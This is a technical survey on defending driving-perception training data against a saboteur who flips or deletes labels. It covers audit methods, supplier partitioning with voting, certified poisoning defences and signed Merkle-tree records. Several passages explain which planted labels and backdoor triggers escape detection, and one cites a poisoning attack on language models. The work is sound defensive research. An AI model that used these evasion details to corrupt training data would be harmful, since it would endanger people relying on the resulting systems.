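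One network had been trained on the corrupted labels. Another was DINOv2, a public image encoder trained without labels, which the researchers left frozen. As a control, they also trained a copy of the first network on correct labels. A real developer could not use this control, because a developer who already had correct labels would not need an audit.

Dey and Islam measured detection by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct one. A perfect audit scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. When the attack aimed to get dogs classified as cats, neighbour disagreement scored 0.546 on the poisoned network's features, 0.967 on DINOv2's and 0.995 on the control's.

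The poisoned network and the control had the same design and used the same images, so the gap between 0.546 and 0.995 comes from the labels they learned. This is strong evidence that a network trained on wrong labels moves the mislabelled images towards their false class, so that when the audit compares them with their neighbours, the labels match.

The poisoned network's loss was slightly more informative, with an AUROC of 0.757. But using it to catch 90 per cent of the planted labels would also have meant deleting 29,393 correctly labelled images, well over half the dataset. Catching the same share with the trimmed prototype audit on DINOv2 features would have meant deleting only 2,082 correctly labelled images.

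### Whether deleting suspects makes the model safe

Dey and Islam also deleted the images that each audit flagged and retrained the network, averaging the results over three runs. SPECTRE used features from the poisoned network, as its designers intended, while the trimmed prototype audit used features from DINOv2.

| Attack | Defence | Images deleted | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
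| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 99.7% | 89.5% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 1.0% | 90.9% |
| Truck to deer | Prototype audit | 2,981 | 0.2% | 92.2% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 94.7% | 89.3% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 51.3% | 89.1% |
| Dog to cat | Prototype audit | 2,728 | 24.3% | 91.9% |

SPECTRE stopped the truck attack, but only by deleting 20 per cent of every class. The prototype audit did slightly better and deleted only 6 per cent of the dataset. A developer with a million labelled objects would lose 200,000 at SPECTRE's rate, probably including many unusual but correct examples that the model needs.

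SPECTRE cannot simply use DINOv2's features, because spectral methods look for a group of images that the trigger has set apart, and a frozen encoder has never learned the trigger. When the researchers applied a related method, activation clustering, to DINOv2's features, its AUROC within the class "cat" dropped from 0.903 to 0.122. Frozen features therefore help audits that compare images with their labels, but not audits that only look for unusual groups.

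On three harder pairs (dog to cat, cat to dog and car to truck), about a quarter of the attack survived the prototype audit. Ordinary confusion explains the smaller part of that, since a network trained on correct labels mistook 6 per cent of the dogs with the trigger for cats. The rest probably survived because these classes look alike. Dey and Islam counted how many images of one class could take the other's label and still match the labels of at least half of their neighbours. They found that 265 dogs could pass as cats but no trucks could pass as deer.

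A developer could make the same count for stop signs and speed-limit signs, using a sample with trusted labels. The count would give only a rough warning, because pairs with counts of 72, 82 and 265 had almost the same attack success, and the researchers tested only one pair with a count of zero.

Better detection did not always produce a safer model. When both methods made the same number of deletions on the dog attack, confident learning detected wrong labels slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.959 against 0.951 for the trimmed prototype audit. After retraining, however, the attack still succeeded 67.3 per cent of the time with confident learning and 25.7 per cent with the prototype audit. Some other reversals in the study were only two or three percentage points, about the size of the variation between runs, but this one is much larger than that variation.

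AUROC is misleading here because it covers the whole ranking, while a developer deletes or reviews only the top. An AUROC of 0.96 means that, on average, 4 per cent of the correct labels rank above a wrong one. With 48,500 correct labels, that is 1,940, which is more than the number of planted labels. In a driving dataset with a million labels, even an AUROC of 0.967 would put about 33,000 other labels ahead of the average planted one. At the 18 seconds per check used earlier, reviewing them would take 165 hours.

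The prototype audit did best, but it found only 1.4 per cent of the label changes in the dog attack when the attacker chose labels to evade it.

Using frozen features takes little computing time. Running DINOv2 over the 50,000 images took less than five minutes, or 8 per cent of the time needed to train the network once, and computing the prototype scores then took under a tenth of a second. It is less certain how well the method transfers to driving. DINOv2 classifies CIFAR-10 images with 96.3 per cent accuracy using nearest neighbours alone, but it may be much worse at telling one small, rain-blurred sign from another.

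### Missing, false and misplaced boxes

Loss inspection also works on boxes if the software adds up the class and position losses from both stages of a two-stage detector. An unlabelled car gets a high loss because the detector detects an object with high confidence where the labels show background. Schubert and colleagues also score every labelled box directly, so a false box gets a high loss even if the detector predicts nothing there.

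In a test on BDD100K, a collection of driving images, 20 per cent of the labels were corrupted at random. A detector trained on the original labels reached an AUROC of 0.963, while one trained on similarly corrupted labels reached 0.922. The best F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are correct, fell further, from 0.57 to 0.36. Training on bad labels therefore weakened the search even when the errors were random.

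The researchers then searched for real errors by reviewing the 200 most suspicious places in each of several datasets. They found 34 errors in BDD100K, 26 of them wrong classes. In KITTI they found 96, mostly boxes around objects hidden behind something else. However, reviewers who use one overall ranking can miss a whole type of error. In MS-COCO, the top 200 included only one missing box, but the researchers found 125 missing boxes when they considered only detections that overlapped no label.

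Two other tools adapt confident learning to boxes. Chachuła and colleagues developed CLOD, which groups overlapping labelled and predicted boxes. A group with only predictions suggests a missing label, one with only labels suggests a false box, and one with conflicting classes suggests a wrong class. Tkachenko, Thyagarajan and Mueller (2023), in *ObjectLab*, instead give each image separate scores for overlooked objects, badly placed boxes and swapped classes, and combine the three. Chachuła and colleagues compared the tools on part of Waymo's public dataset, with random errors added:

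| Error | AUROC of CLOD | AUROC of ObjectLab |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | 0.746 | 0.854 |
| Missing box | 0.705 | 0.564 |
| False box | 0.967 | Not covered |
| Shifted box | 0.845 | 0.851 |
| Wrong box size | 0.825 | 0.828 |

Both tools had the most trouble finding missing boxes, which a saboteur could most easily pass off as honest mistakes. CLOD caught nearly 80 per cent of missing boxes only by also wrongly flagging about 30 per cent of the correct cases. In another test, it did little better than chance at detecting boxes that the researchers had moved or resized by a quarter of their dimensions.

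ObjectLab checks for swapped classes and overlooked objects using only detections with a confidence of at least 95 per cent. That rule avoids many false alarms in ordinary data. On the corrupted wet-night slice, however, a detector that gave the signs a score of 0.4 for "stop" would not trigger either check. CLOD has no such cut-off, but it also flagged correctly labelled objects that were hard to see because of water on the camera lens. Reviewers would therefore have to check correct labels from wet nights as well as planted ones.

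Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them*, trained a separate network to find labelling errors. They randomly deleted some labels, added false ones and changed the class of others, then gave the network the image, the damaged labels and an ordinary model's predictions. On Cityscapes, where the labels outline objects pixel by pixel, the network found 96 per cent of the errors introduced this way, and 40 per cent of its error reports were correct.

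On real errors in the same dataset, the network found 323 of 459, or 70 per cent, and only about one alarm in 15 was correct. The 70 per cent is probably too high, because the researchers had compiled the list of real errors partly from the network's alarms. A network trained on errors made by a program finds such errors more easily than errors made by people.

The network performed slightly better when the researchers withheld the camera image and supplied only the labels, the predictions and a map of the differences between them. It apparently worked mainly by picking out the differences that mattered. If the ordinary model had learned the saboteur's labels, its predictions would mostly match them, leaving few differences for the network to detect.

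### Objects that persist over time

Video and lidar provide evidence of labelling errors that single images lack. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) describes Fixy, a tool that the Toyota Research Institute and Stanford University built to check labels from commercial suppliers. Fixy looks for objects that a lidar model tracks over time but that the annotators never labelled.

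Fixy first links boxes that overlap within a frame and from one frame to the next. From existing labels, it learns which sizes and speeds are normal for each class. It then scores each unlabelled track by the average logarithm of how normal its measurements are. In the researchers' example, a missed truck appears in two frames with normality scores of 0.37 and 0.39 for its volume and 0.21 for its speed:

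(ln 0.37 + ln 0.39 + ln 0.21) / 3 = −1.17

Tracks of more plausible objects get higher scores and appear nearer the top of the auditors' list. A false detection that jumps about or changes size gets a low score.

In one 15-second scene, an exhaustive check found 24 objects that the supplier had missed completely. Fixy ranked 18 of them among its top ten suspected errors for each class. It also found a motorcycle, visible for less than a second, that the institute's own auditors had missed. In a public dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft, the researchers found unlabelled objects in 32 of 46 scenes. Of Fixy's top ten suspected errors, 69 per cent were real, compared with 32 to 39 per cent for hand-written rules.

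These results come from real suppliers' mistakes, so they are more useful than tests on random errors. But they concern missing labels for cars, trucks, pedestrians and motorcycles. A saboteur who deleted enough pedestrian labels could also weaken the lidar model. Kang and colleagues say their tool did better on the institute's data partly because the model was trained on labels that auditors had already corrected.

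Simple rules can find other inconsistencies without a model. *Automated Quality Check of Sensor Data Annotations* (2026) describes software that reads only the label files. The software checked 1,651,208 boxes, outlines and attributes and found errors in 2.18 per cent of them, all of which human reviewers had missed. Such rules might catch a sign whose class changes halfway along its track, but not one that a saboteur gave the same false class in every frame.

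### Lidar, cameras and the size of a car

When data from two sensors conflict about an object, the label may be wrong, but the conflict often has an innocent explanation. *AutoExpert* reports that many 3D boxes in PandaSet, another driving dataset, surround objects that are invisible in the camera images. The researchers relabelled 200 frames to get boxes that matched the data from both sensors.

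Timing also causes disagreements. A rotating lidar takes about a tenth of a second to scan its surroundings, so it may detect a moving car slightly before or after the moment the label refers to. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses the object's motion to correct the resulting errors. In one of its examples, the gap is 20 milliseconds. A car travelling at 30 metres per second moves 0.6 metres in that time.

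The same arithmetic helps identify deliberate shifts. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 14 centimetres during a whole scan, so timing cannot explain a pedestrian's box that is 2 metres too far away. The lidar points would also be visibly outside the box.

Labels can also be checked against cars' known dimensions. *Improving 3D Labeling in Self-Driving by Inferring Vehicle Information* (2026) uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, to identify a car's make and model and look up its factory size. In Waymo's public data, the label on a Toyota Prius was 0.4 metres too wide because it included the mirrors, and the label on a Ford pickup was 0.92 metres too tall, apparently because of an antenna. This method could expose shrunken or enlarged boxes on common cars, but it cannot check boxes on pedestrians, who have no standard size.

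### Vision-language models as second readers

A vision-language model can also check labels against images, much as a human reviewer would. In the Mercedes-Benz study, an ordinary detector first finds places where its predictions differ from the labels. Software crops the image around each place and draws the box on it, and a vision-language model then judges whether the box contains the named object and fits it well. The researchers tested several models on KITTI after corrupting about 30 per cent of the labels at random.

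| Random error | Share caught by GPT-4.1 | Share caught by Llama after extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | 95% | 97% |
| Missing box | 80% | 95% |
| False box | 100% | 100% |
| Misplaced box | 59% | 90% |

The Llama model had received extra training on examples of similar errors, and before that it detected only 14 per cent of the misplaced boxes. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. Current ones are much stronger and would probably need less extra training.

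The system flagged 71 objects in the original KITTI labels, and the researchers confirmed that 39 of them were labelled wrongly. Many of these errors involved objects completely hidden from the camera.

Vasa and colleagues also tried a detector trained on corrupted labels, this time on nuImages. Only 19 per cent of the places it flagged were real errors, but the vision-language model rejected most of the false alarms, which raised that share to 78 per cent. The whole system found 77 per cent of the planted errors.

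That result is less reassuring than it looks, because the researchers had corrupted 15 per cent of the labels at random. A detector that had learned a consistent fault would not have picked out the affected signs, so the vision-language model would never have received them. A developer can avoid this weakness by sending every label in a dangerous slice straight to that model. The prompt should leave out the existing label, for the same reason that a human auditor should not see it.

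### Few tests involve targeted errors

Nearly all published tests on driving data use errors that a program scattered at random or that annotators made by accident. Schubert and colleagues restricted their BDD100K benchmark to clear daytime images so that the original labels would be as accurate as possible. None of these studies tests whether its tool finds errors planted in one class under one condition.

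Dey and Islam tested targeted errors, but on small still images without bounding boxes or weather. They also audited for labels chosen to hide an artificial trigger, which is a different task from finding mislabelled stop signs that share a natural condition.

Research on backdoors in object detectors doesn't fill the gap. *ODPure* (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes defences for detectors as comparatively underexplored, and those it discusses inspect models, outputs or incoming images rather than training labels. Its own method makes altered copies of each incoming image, with changes such as blur and artificial snow, then repairs the copies and keeps the objects that appear consistently. This works because pasted triggers are fragile, but triggers such as rain and darkness probably aren't.

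A more relevant experiment would be fairly simple. A researcher could take the night-time rain images in a public dataset, relabel 60 per cent of the objects in one class, train a detector on the dataset, and run each tool. Until someone publishes such a test, predictions about how the tools would handle mislabelled stop signs on wet nights have to be based on how the methods work.

### Which checks would find the wet-night stop signs

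The table gives the likely result for the 600 corrupted signs, first if the saboteur labels them "speed limit" and then if the saboteur deletes their boxes instead.

| Check | Finds the changed classes? | Finds the deleted boxes? |
|---|---|---|
| Confident learning or loss, using a model trained on the same labels | Probably not | Probably not |
| Neighbours in frozen features | Yes, if the neighbours are other signs in other conditions | No, as there is no label to compare |
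| Prototypes in frozen features | Probably, if the signs are clear enough | No, for the same reason |
| SPECTRE | Possibly, along with many correct labels | No, for the same reason |
| Consistency along a track | Not if every frame has the same false class | Not if the whole track is missing |
| Lidar | Seldom | Possibly, if a separately trained model detects signs |
| Map | Yes, for permanent signs on the map | Yes, for permanent signs on the map |
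| Vision-language model | Probably, if it reads every sign | Only if it searches whole images |

Neighbour disagreement could easily miss false labels in driving footage. If a sign appears in 20 frames and the saboteur relabels all of them, the 19 images most similar to any one of those frames are likely to show the same sign with the same false label. With k = 20, the disagreement score would then be at most 0.05. The audit therefore has to exclude other frames of the same sign when it selects neighbours.

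Weather can also cause errors in this check. Suppose a share w of a wet-night stop sign's neighbours are also wet-night stop signs, and the rest are correctly labelled stop signs from other conditions. A relabelled wet-night sign then scores 1 − 0.6w on average, and a correctly labelled one scores 0.6w. If all the neighbours come from wet nights, these scores are 0.4 and 0.6, so an audit that flags anything above one half would flag the correct labels instead of the wrong ones. This reversal happens once w exceeds about 83 per cent. Choosing neighbours only from dry or daytime footage avoids the problem if the weather labels are right.

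Prototypes should work better when only a small part of the data is corrupted. The average for "stop" comes from 19,400 signs, 98 per cent of them filmed in other conditions. If the dataset also has 50,000 real speed-limit signs, the 600 false ones barely affect the speed-limit average. Darkness would make a wet-night sign less similar to both averages by roughly the same amount, so the result would depend on the sign's shape and colour. A saboteur who relabelled only badly blurred signs could still avoid detection.

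The map check needs no neural network. Software uses the car's position to match each labelled sign to the map, then looks for conflicts. Suppose 2 per cent of correct labels fail to match because of positioning errors or roadworks. The software would report about 988 conflicts across all 20,000 stop signs, which reviewers might attribute to an outdated map. Sorting the conflicts by condition would show that 608 of them are among the 1,000 wet-night signs, a rate of 61 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for the other signs.

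The same comparison works without a finished map if several cars have passed the junction. If annotators labelled a sign "stop" on every dry day and "speed limit" on every wet night, the sign almost certainly did not change, and one set of labels is wrong. This check reveals a saboteur who controls only the wet-night labels, but not one who has altered every record of that junction.

A vision-language model is more useful than a map for checking temporary signs and pedestrians, which maps leave out. If it caught 95 per cent of wrong classes and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of correct ones, it would flag about 590 of the 1,000 wet-night stop signs. Those error rates are optimistic for blurred pictures, but even a much weaker model would flag an unusual number of those signs. Lidar does not depend on daylight, so it can help reveal pedestrians whose labels were deleted. A person should check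 any unlabelled, human-sized object moving at walking speed, but the model that finds these objects should be trained on labels that did not come from the suspected supplier.

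## Dividing the work and training models that tolerate bad labels

Some wrong labels will get past any audit. A developer can still limit the damage by restricting how much of a slice of the data any one party labels, and by training models so that a minority of wrong labels has little influence.

### Giving each supplier a random share

Suppose the developer splits its footage at random among five suppliers, so that each labels about 200 of the 1,000 stop signs filmed on wet nights. A corrupt supplier that mislabels its whole share as speed-limit signs produces a flip rate of only 20 per cent, well below the 50 per cent at which an ideal model changes its answer. The developer doesn't have to know which supplier is corrupt. A random split also protects slices that nobody has thought of, and it prevents the model from distinguishing between suppliers' footage, which might be possible if each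 supplier labelled a different city.

The developer has to make the split itself, since a dishonest team lead could steer wet-night clips to accomplices. It should also assign whole clips, so that the same supplier labels a given sign in every frame. This makes the suppliers' shares uneven in small slices. If a slice's labels come from 50 physical signs, a supplier will almost never get more than half of the signs, but if they come from only five, a particular supplier has about a 6 per cent chance of getting three or more.

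Blurred signs have a lower tipping point, so the random split protects them less. With one corrupt supplier out of five, the model still outputs "stop" only if training on correct labels would have given that class a probability above 0.625. With two colluding suppliers, the threshold rises to 0.83, so the model would misread many blurred signs. With three, it would misread even the clearest signs. Rare classes, like the trucks in Dahme's recordings, can also tip when well under half of their labels are wrong. A network that memorises its labels could misread about a fifth of the signs even when only one supplier is corrupt.

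The split also fails if all the suppliers correct boxes from the same auto-labelling model, because someone who tampers with that model can mislabel all 1,000 signs. If the annotators then correct only 40 per cent of the errors, the flip rate would be 60 per cent even if every supplier is honest. A shared subcontractor creates the same problem.

### Training one model per supplier

The developer could also keep the suppliers' labels separate, train five models and take a majority vote of their outputs. If two corrupted models output "speed limit" and the other three output "stop", the result is "stop".

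The table gives the share of wet-night stop signs that the vote would get right if the corrupted models were always wrong, the sound models made mistakes independently, and every wrong answer was "speed limit".

| Corrupted suppliers | Each sound model right 95% of the time | Each sound model right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| 1 | 98.6% | 94.8% |
| 2 | 85.7% | 72.9% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% |

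Real models would probably make many of the same mistakes, because glare that hides a sign from one model tends to hide it from the others. Voting still has an advantage over pooling the labels when signs are blurred. A model trained only on honest labels outputs "stop" when it gives that class a probability above 0.5, but adding labels from two corrupt suppliers to the pool raises that threshold to 0.83.

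Each model learns from only a fifth of the data, which makes it less accurate. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, measured the resulting loss of accuracy on 1.28 million small ImageNet pictures in 1,000 classes. One model trained on everything was right 52.5 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell to 35.9 per cent with three voting models, 32.1 per cent with four and 26.0 per cent with seven. The voting models were also smaller, but that explains little of the loss, because a network as small as those in the four-model vote scored 50.7 per cent when it trained on all the pictures.

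Accuracy fell much less on an easier task. When the right class only had to be among a model's first 100 guesses, four voting models scored 92.0 per cent, against 97.0 per cent for one. A driving model has far fewer than 1,000 classes, so it might lose less accuracy overall, but the loss could be greater on rare slices because they have the least data.

In the same tests, four models also took about twice as long as one to classify the validation pictures. If the car has limited computing power, a developer could have the models vote offline and train a single model on the resulting labels.

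The developer has to divide the training data by supplier. If it mixes all the labels and then splits them at random, one corrupt supplier's labels reach every model. Wang and Feizi's experiments suggest that a vote among the models could then still stop a faint trigger but not a conspicuous one, although their attack altered images as well as labels. With a large black patch as the trigger and 384 poisoned pictures, the attack succeeded 98.3 per cent of the time against one model and 97.3 per cent against a vote of 16 models. With a single black pixel as the trigger and 1,281 poisoned pictures, the vote cut the success rate from 67.4 to 0.35 per cent, because each of the 16 models had too few poisoned examples to learn the trigger. A wet night used as a trigger would probably work more like the large patch, because rain and darkness are conspicuous.

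### Certificates for single predictions

Some researchers have tried to prove how many wrong labels a model can tolerate. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) derives upper limits on a model's overall test error. For pictures of two handwritten digits, the limit was 7 per cent, provided the attacker could not influence the filter that removed outliers. A driving model could stay within a similar limit and still fail on every stop sign on wet nights, because those signs make up only 0.1 per cent of the objects in the example.

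A pointwise certificate applies to one prediction. It gives a number of label changes that provably cannot alter the model's answer for a particular image. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, introduced the first such certificates for data poisoning. In principle, their method flips each training label at random with probability q, trains a model, repeats this many times and takes a vote. If one answer wins by a wide enough margin, a few deliberate flips cannot overturn it. With two classes, the vote withstands r flips if

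r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) · log(q/(1 − q)))

where p is the winner's share of the vote. If p is 0.99, the formula certifies 19 flips at q = 0.4 but only one at q = 0.12. More noise therefore buys more protection for a given margin, but it also makes wide margins harder to get.

Training thousands of models would be impractical, so Rosenfeld and colleagues used a simple linear classifier, for which they could calculate a bound on the vote directly. On CIFAR-10, half the test images were both correctly classified and certified against 175 flipped labels. The researchers also trained models on 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish. By flipping at most 23 labels, chosen separately for each test image, they could change over 99 per cent of an undefended model's answers. Their own model was provably correct on 81.3 per cent of test images against the same number of flips.

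### Deep Partition Aggregation

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtained larger certificates by voting among models trained on separate parts of the data. Software assigns each example to one of k parts by a fixed rule, and each part trains one model. A changed label can then affect only one vote. If n₁ models choose the winning class and n₂ choose the runner-up, the answer is safe against about

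(n₁ − n₂)/2

flips, rounded down, because each switched vote narrows the gap by two. A result of 190 votes to 5 withstands 92 flips. The certificate can never exceed k/2.

The general version of the method also covers added and deleted images. A second version, SS-DPA, covers only label flips and assumes the images have not been tampered with, so one network can first learn visual features from all the images without their labels. Each voting model is then a simple classifier trained on those features using the labels in its own part. Levine and Feizi tested both versions on GTSRB, which has 39,209 training photographs of traffic signs in 43 classes.

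| Version | Voting models | Flips that half the test images withstand | Accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 50 | 10 | 89.2% | 73.9% |
| General | 100 | 2 | 55.9% | 35.6% |
| Label flips only | 50 | 25 | 97.1% | 96.4% |
| Label flips only | 100 | 50 | 96.8% | 95.0% |
| Label flips only | 200 | 99 | 96.3% | 91.5% |
| Label flips only | 400 | 176 | 95.8% | 83.6% |

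The paper reports 20 and 4 changes for the general version, but a flip counts as two changes there, a deletion and an addition.

The best result, 176 flips, is 0.45 per cent of the training labels, or nearly a fifth of an average class. The saboteur in the stop-sign example would exceed it with 600 flips. The same formula gives a more useful guarantee if each part holds one supplier's labels, because the limit is then a number of suppliers instead of a number of flips. A unanimous vote of five models withstands two corrupt suppliers, however many labels they change. A four-to-one vote withstands one, and a three-to-two vote withstands none.

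### Progress since 2020

Later work raised these numbers. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes a version with overlapping parts, which increased the share of certified traffic-sign images by up to 4.77 percentage points. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, used better data augmentation so that each model could learn from fewer examples and more models could vote. This more than tripled the number of changes that the general method could withstand on GTSRB at similar accuracy.

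The older certificates assume that a single flipped label can change a model's vote, which is usually far too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many flips each model can withstand. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of 10 models was certified against 219 flips for the median correctly classified image, compared with 173 for an ensemble of 1,000. A single model trained on all the data often did better than the ensembles, and some of its predictions remained certified at 1,000 flips, or 2 per cent of the training labels.

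This weakens the case for splitting data into hundreds of parts, but not the case for separating suppliers, because one corrupt supplier can flip far more than 1,000 labels. The calculation is exact only for infinitely wide neural networks, and for real networks it is an approximation that improves with width.

Partition voting has spread beyond images. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies it to networks that process graphs, where an earlier exact method could handle only 20 to 40 labels. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) reports a test on language models in which an attacker manipulated a tenth of the training examples. One attack, meant to insert references to Starbucks, succeeded 37.1 per cent of the time against a single model and 3.0 per cent against a vote of 20 models. Voting can help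 in practice even when an attack is too large for a useful certificate.

### Why the guarantee may not reach a wet night

A certificate of 50 flips means that if at most 50 of the labels the developer received are wrong, training on the correct labels would have produced the same answer for that image. That answer may still be wrong, and the certificate does not cover attacks that change more than 50 labels.

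The headline figures are for the median image, so half the test images have smaller certificates or none. That half could include every image of a stop sign on a wet night. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) shows examples of handwritten digits that a linear model classified differently after one or two changes to the training labels.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues' method helps explain why rare images are more vulnerable to bad labels. In one version, each training label is weighted by how closely its image resembles the test image. Suppose an image of a sign has 100 close matches with a weight of 5 each and 1,000 distant ones with a weight of 0.1 each, all labelled "stop". The total is 600, and flipping a close match's label lowers it by 10, so the answer withstands 60 flips. If the image has only 20 close matches, the total is 200 and the answer withstands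 20 flips.

Wang, Levine and Feizi conjecture that the number of poisoned examples any defence can tolerate is proportional to N/n, where N is the size of the dataset and n is the number of clean examples needed to get a particular image right. They proved this for several simplified problems. If a wet-night sign takes 20 times as many clean examples to learn as a daytime sign, a defence could tolerate only a twentieth as many poisoned examples for it. Jagielski and colleagues proved that if a dataset of N examples contains k subgroups, an attacker can defeat any model that decides subgroup by subgroup by adding at most N/k examples. With a million objects and 1,000 subgroups, that is no more than 1,000 examples.

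Experiments on altered test images, a different kind of attack, also found large gaps between classes. In *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020), a certified model for CIFAR-10 made many more errors on cats and dogs than on cars and ships. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) reports that at a high noise level, more than three quarters of the classes had zero accuracy. A developer should therefore calculate certificates separately for each dangerous slice.

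These certificates also do not cover object detectors, which have to find objects as well as name them. A developer could still combine detectors by majority vote, keeping a box when at least three of five models draw one in roughly the same place. If two suppliers have deleted the boxes around pedestrians, the other three models must all find a pedestrian for the box to be kept. Requiring only two models to agree would make deletion harder, but it would let two corrupt suppliers create false boxes by themselves.

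### Training against an imaginary saboteur

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks while it learns. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) adapts it to wrong labels in a method called FLORAL. The method uses a support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary between two classes depends on a limited number of influential examples. In each round, a simulated attacker lists the most influential examples and flips the labels of a random selection of them, and the classifier then adjusts to the altered labels. Over many rounds, the boundary should depend less on any particular label.

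The researchers tested FLORAL on film reviews, using features from the language model RoBERTa. With 40 per cent of the training labels flipped, FLORAL classified 86.4 per cent of test reviews correctly, compared with 77.2 per cent for RoBERTa itself. But an ordinary support vector machine on the same features reached 85.8 per cent, so the adversarial training added less than a percentage point. It helped more on an artificial dataset with two classes, where FLORAL scored 76.8 per cent and the ordinary support vector machine 71.7 per cent with a quarter of the labels flipped.

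FLORAL also corrected 25 to 35 per cent of the planted labels as it trained. Correcting 30 per cent of the 600 false stop-sign labels would lower the flip rate from 60 to 42 per cent, which in the ideal case is enough to restore the right answer on clear signs. This estimate is speculative, because Bal and colleagues measured accuracy across whole datasets, and an attack on a small slice might barely affect the examples that FLORAL identifies as influential.

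### A small set of trusted labels

Needing fewer of a supplier's labels also limits its influence. In Levine and Feizi's traffic-sign experiments, a network first learned features from unlabelled images, and 50 label-flip models then used those features. Each model trained on about 784 labels, or 18 per class, and the models averaged 96.4 per cent accuracy. Models in the general version, which had to learn everything from a similar number of labelled images, averaged 73.9 per cent. Even with two or three labels per class, the models that used the shared features averaged 83.6 per cent.

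A developer's own staff could produce a few hundred labels in a day or two, but they would have to deliberately include scenes from wet nights. Levine and Feizi suggest that when they split the data into many small parts, some models had no training examples of certain signs in certain lighting.

Trusted labels can also outweigh a supplier's. If the developer has h trusted wet-night stop signs and counts each one w times in training, the flip rate becomes

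600/(1,000 + w · h)

With 50 trusted signs, any weight above 4 brings it below one half, and a weight of 20 lowers it to 30 per cent. At very high weights, however, the model may memorise those 50 signs instead of learning from them.

*Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (2018) proposes a less direct use of trusted data, called Gold Loss Correction. A model first learns from the untrusted labels. Its predictions on the trusted examples are used to estimate how often each true class receives each wrong label, and a second model is trained with a correction for those errors. The standard estimate covers a whole class, so it would put the error rate for stop signs at about 3 per cent and leave the wet-night fault in place. A separate estimate for wet nights would be near 60 per cent, and the correction could then work.

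Some methods work without trusted labels. Ghosh and Lan (2021), in *Do We Really Need Gold Samples for Sample Weighting under Label Noise?*, studied a system that uses a small clean set to learn which training examples to give less weight. They replaced the clean set with a loss function that tolerates noisy labels, such as mean absolute error, and the system performed about as well on standard tests. This approach would probably fail on the stop signs, because when 60 per cent of the labels in a slice give the same wrong class, that class minimises the mean absolute error. The developer therefore needs correct labels from somewhere else.

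## Supplier controls, signed records and legal duties

A developer that gets correct labels from another source still has to find the wrong ones in its archive and work out which models were trained on them. Both tasks depend on detailed records of who made each label and how.

### Tracing a bad label

The invented record below belongs to one stop sign from a wet night that an annotator has labelled as a speed-limit sign.

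| Entry | Content | What it helps to find |
|---|---|---|
| Footage | Clip 48210, frame 112 | Other labels on the same sign |
| Annotator | Supplier B, worker 0417 | Everything else from that account |
| Instructions | Version 12 | Labels made under the same rule |
| Tool | Pre-labelling model 3.4, which proposed "stop" | Errors that began with the model |
| Review | Worker 0902, approved unchanged | Other approvals by that reviewer |
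| Later edits | None | Changes by administrators |
| Use | Dataset 7, auto-labeller 5, driving models 21 to 24 | Models to retrain |

The tool entry can show whether an annotator's error is suspicious. Someone who accepted a wrong proposal may have trusted the software, but worker 0417 changed a correct proposal to a wrong one.

Such records also make an investigation much quicker. If 200 annotators shared a million labels equally, each produced 5,000. At 18 seconds per label, reviewing one annotator's work takes 25 hours, while reviewing the whole dataset takes 5,000 hours.

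A missing box has no record of its own, so to trace who left out a pedestrian, the developer also needs an entry for each frame stating who searched it and for which classes.

### Hashes, Merkle trees and signatures

Records are of little use if the attacker can rewrite them. Dahme, whose experiment made a classifier mistake trucks for cars, proposes protecting labels with hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. For each sound clip i, Dahme calculates

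ℓᵢ = SHA-256(idᵢ ‖ yᵢ ‖ aᵢ ‖ fᵢ)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and ‖ means joining end to end. The joined items are the clip's identifier, its label yᵢ, a hash of the recording and a hash of the features computed from it. A developer of driving systems could also include the annotator, the labelling instructions and the labelling tool.

A Merkle tree combines these hashes into one. With four labels, the calculation is

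h₁₂ = SHA-256(ℓ₁ ‖ ℓ₂)

h₃₄ = SHA-256(ℓ₃ ‖ ℓ₄)

root = SHA-256(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

Changing the third label changes ℓ₃, h₃₄ and the root, but not h₁₂. Comparing the new tree with a saved copy, level by level, therefore locates the altered label. A tree for a million labels has 20 levels, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, so proving that a particular label belongs to the dataset takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

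The root needs a digital signature because an attacker who replaced both the labels and the root would otherwise leave no mismatch. The signer uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. In Dahme's design, each stage of data preparation signs its output and the next stage checks it. The training software recalculates the root before loading any data and stops if the root does not match. Publishing the root in an append-only log prevents anyone from quietly replacing it later.

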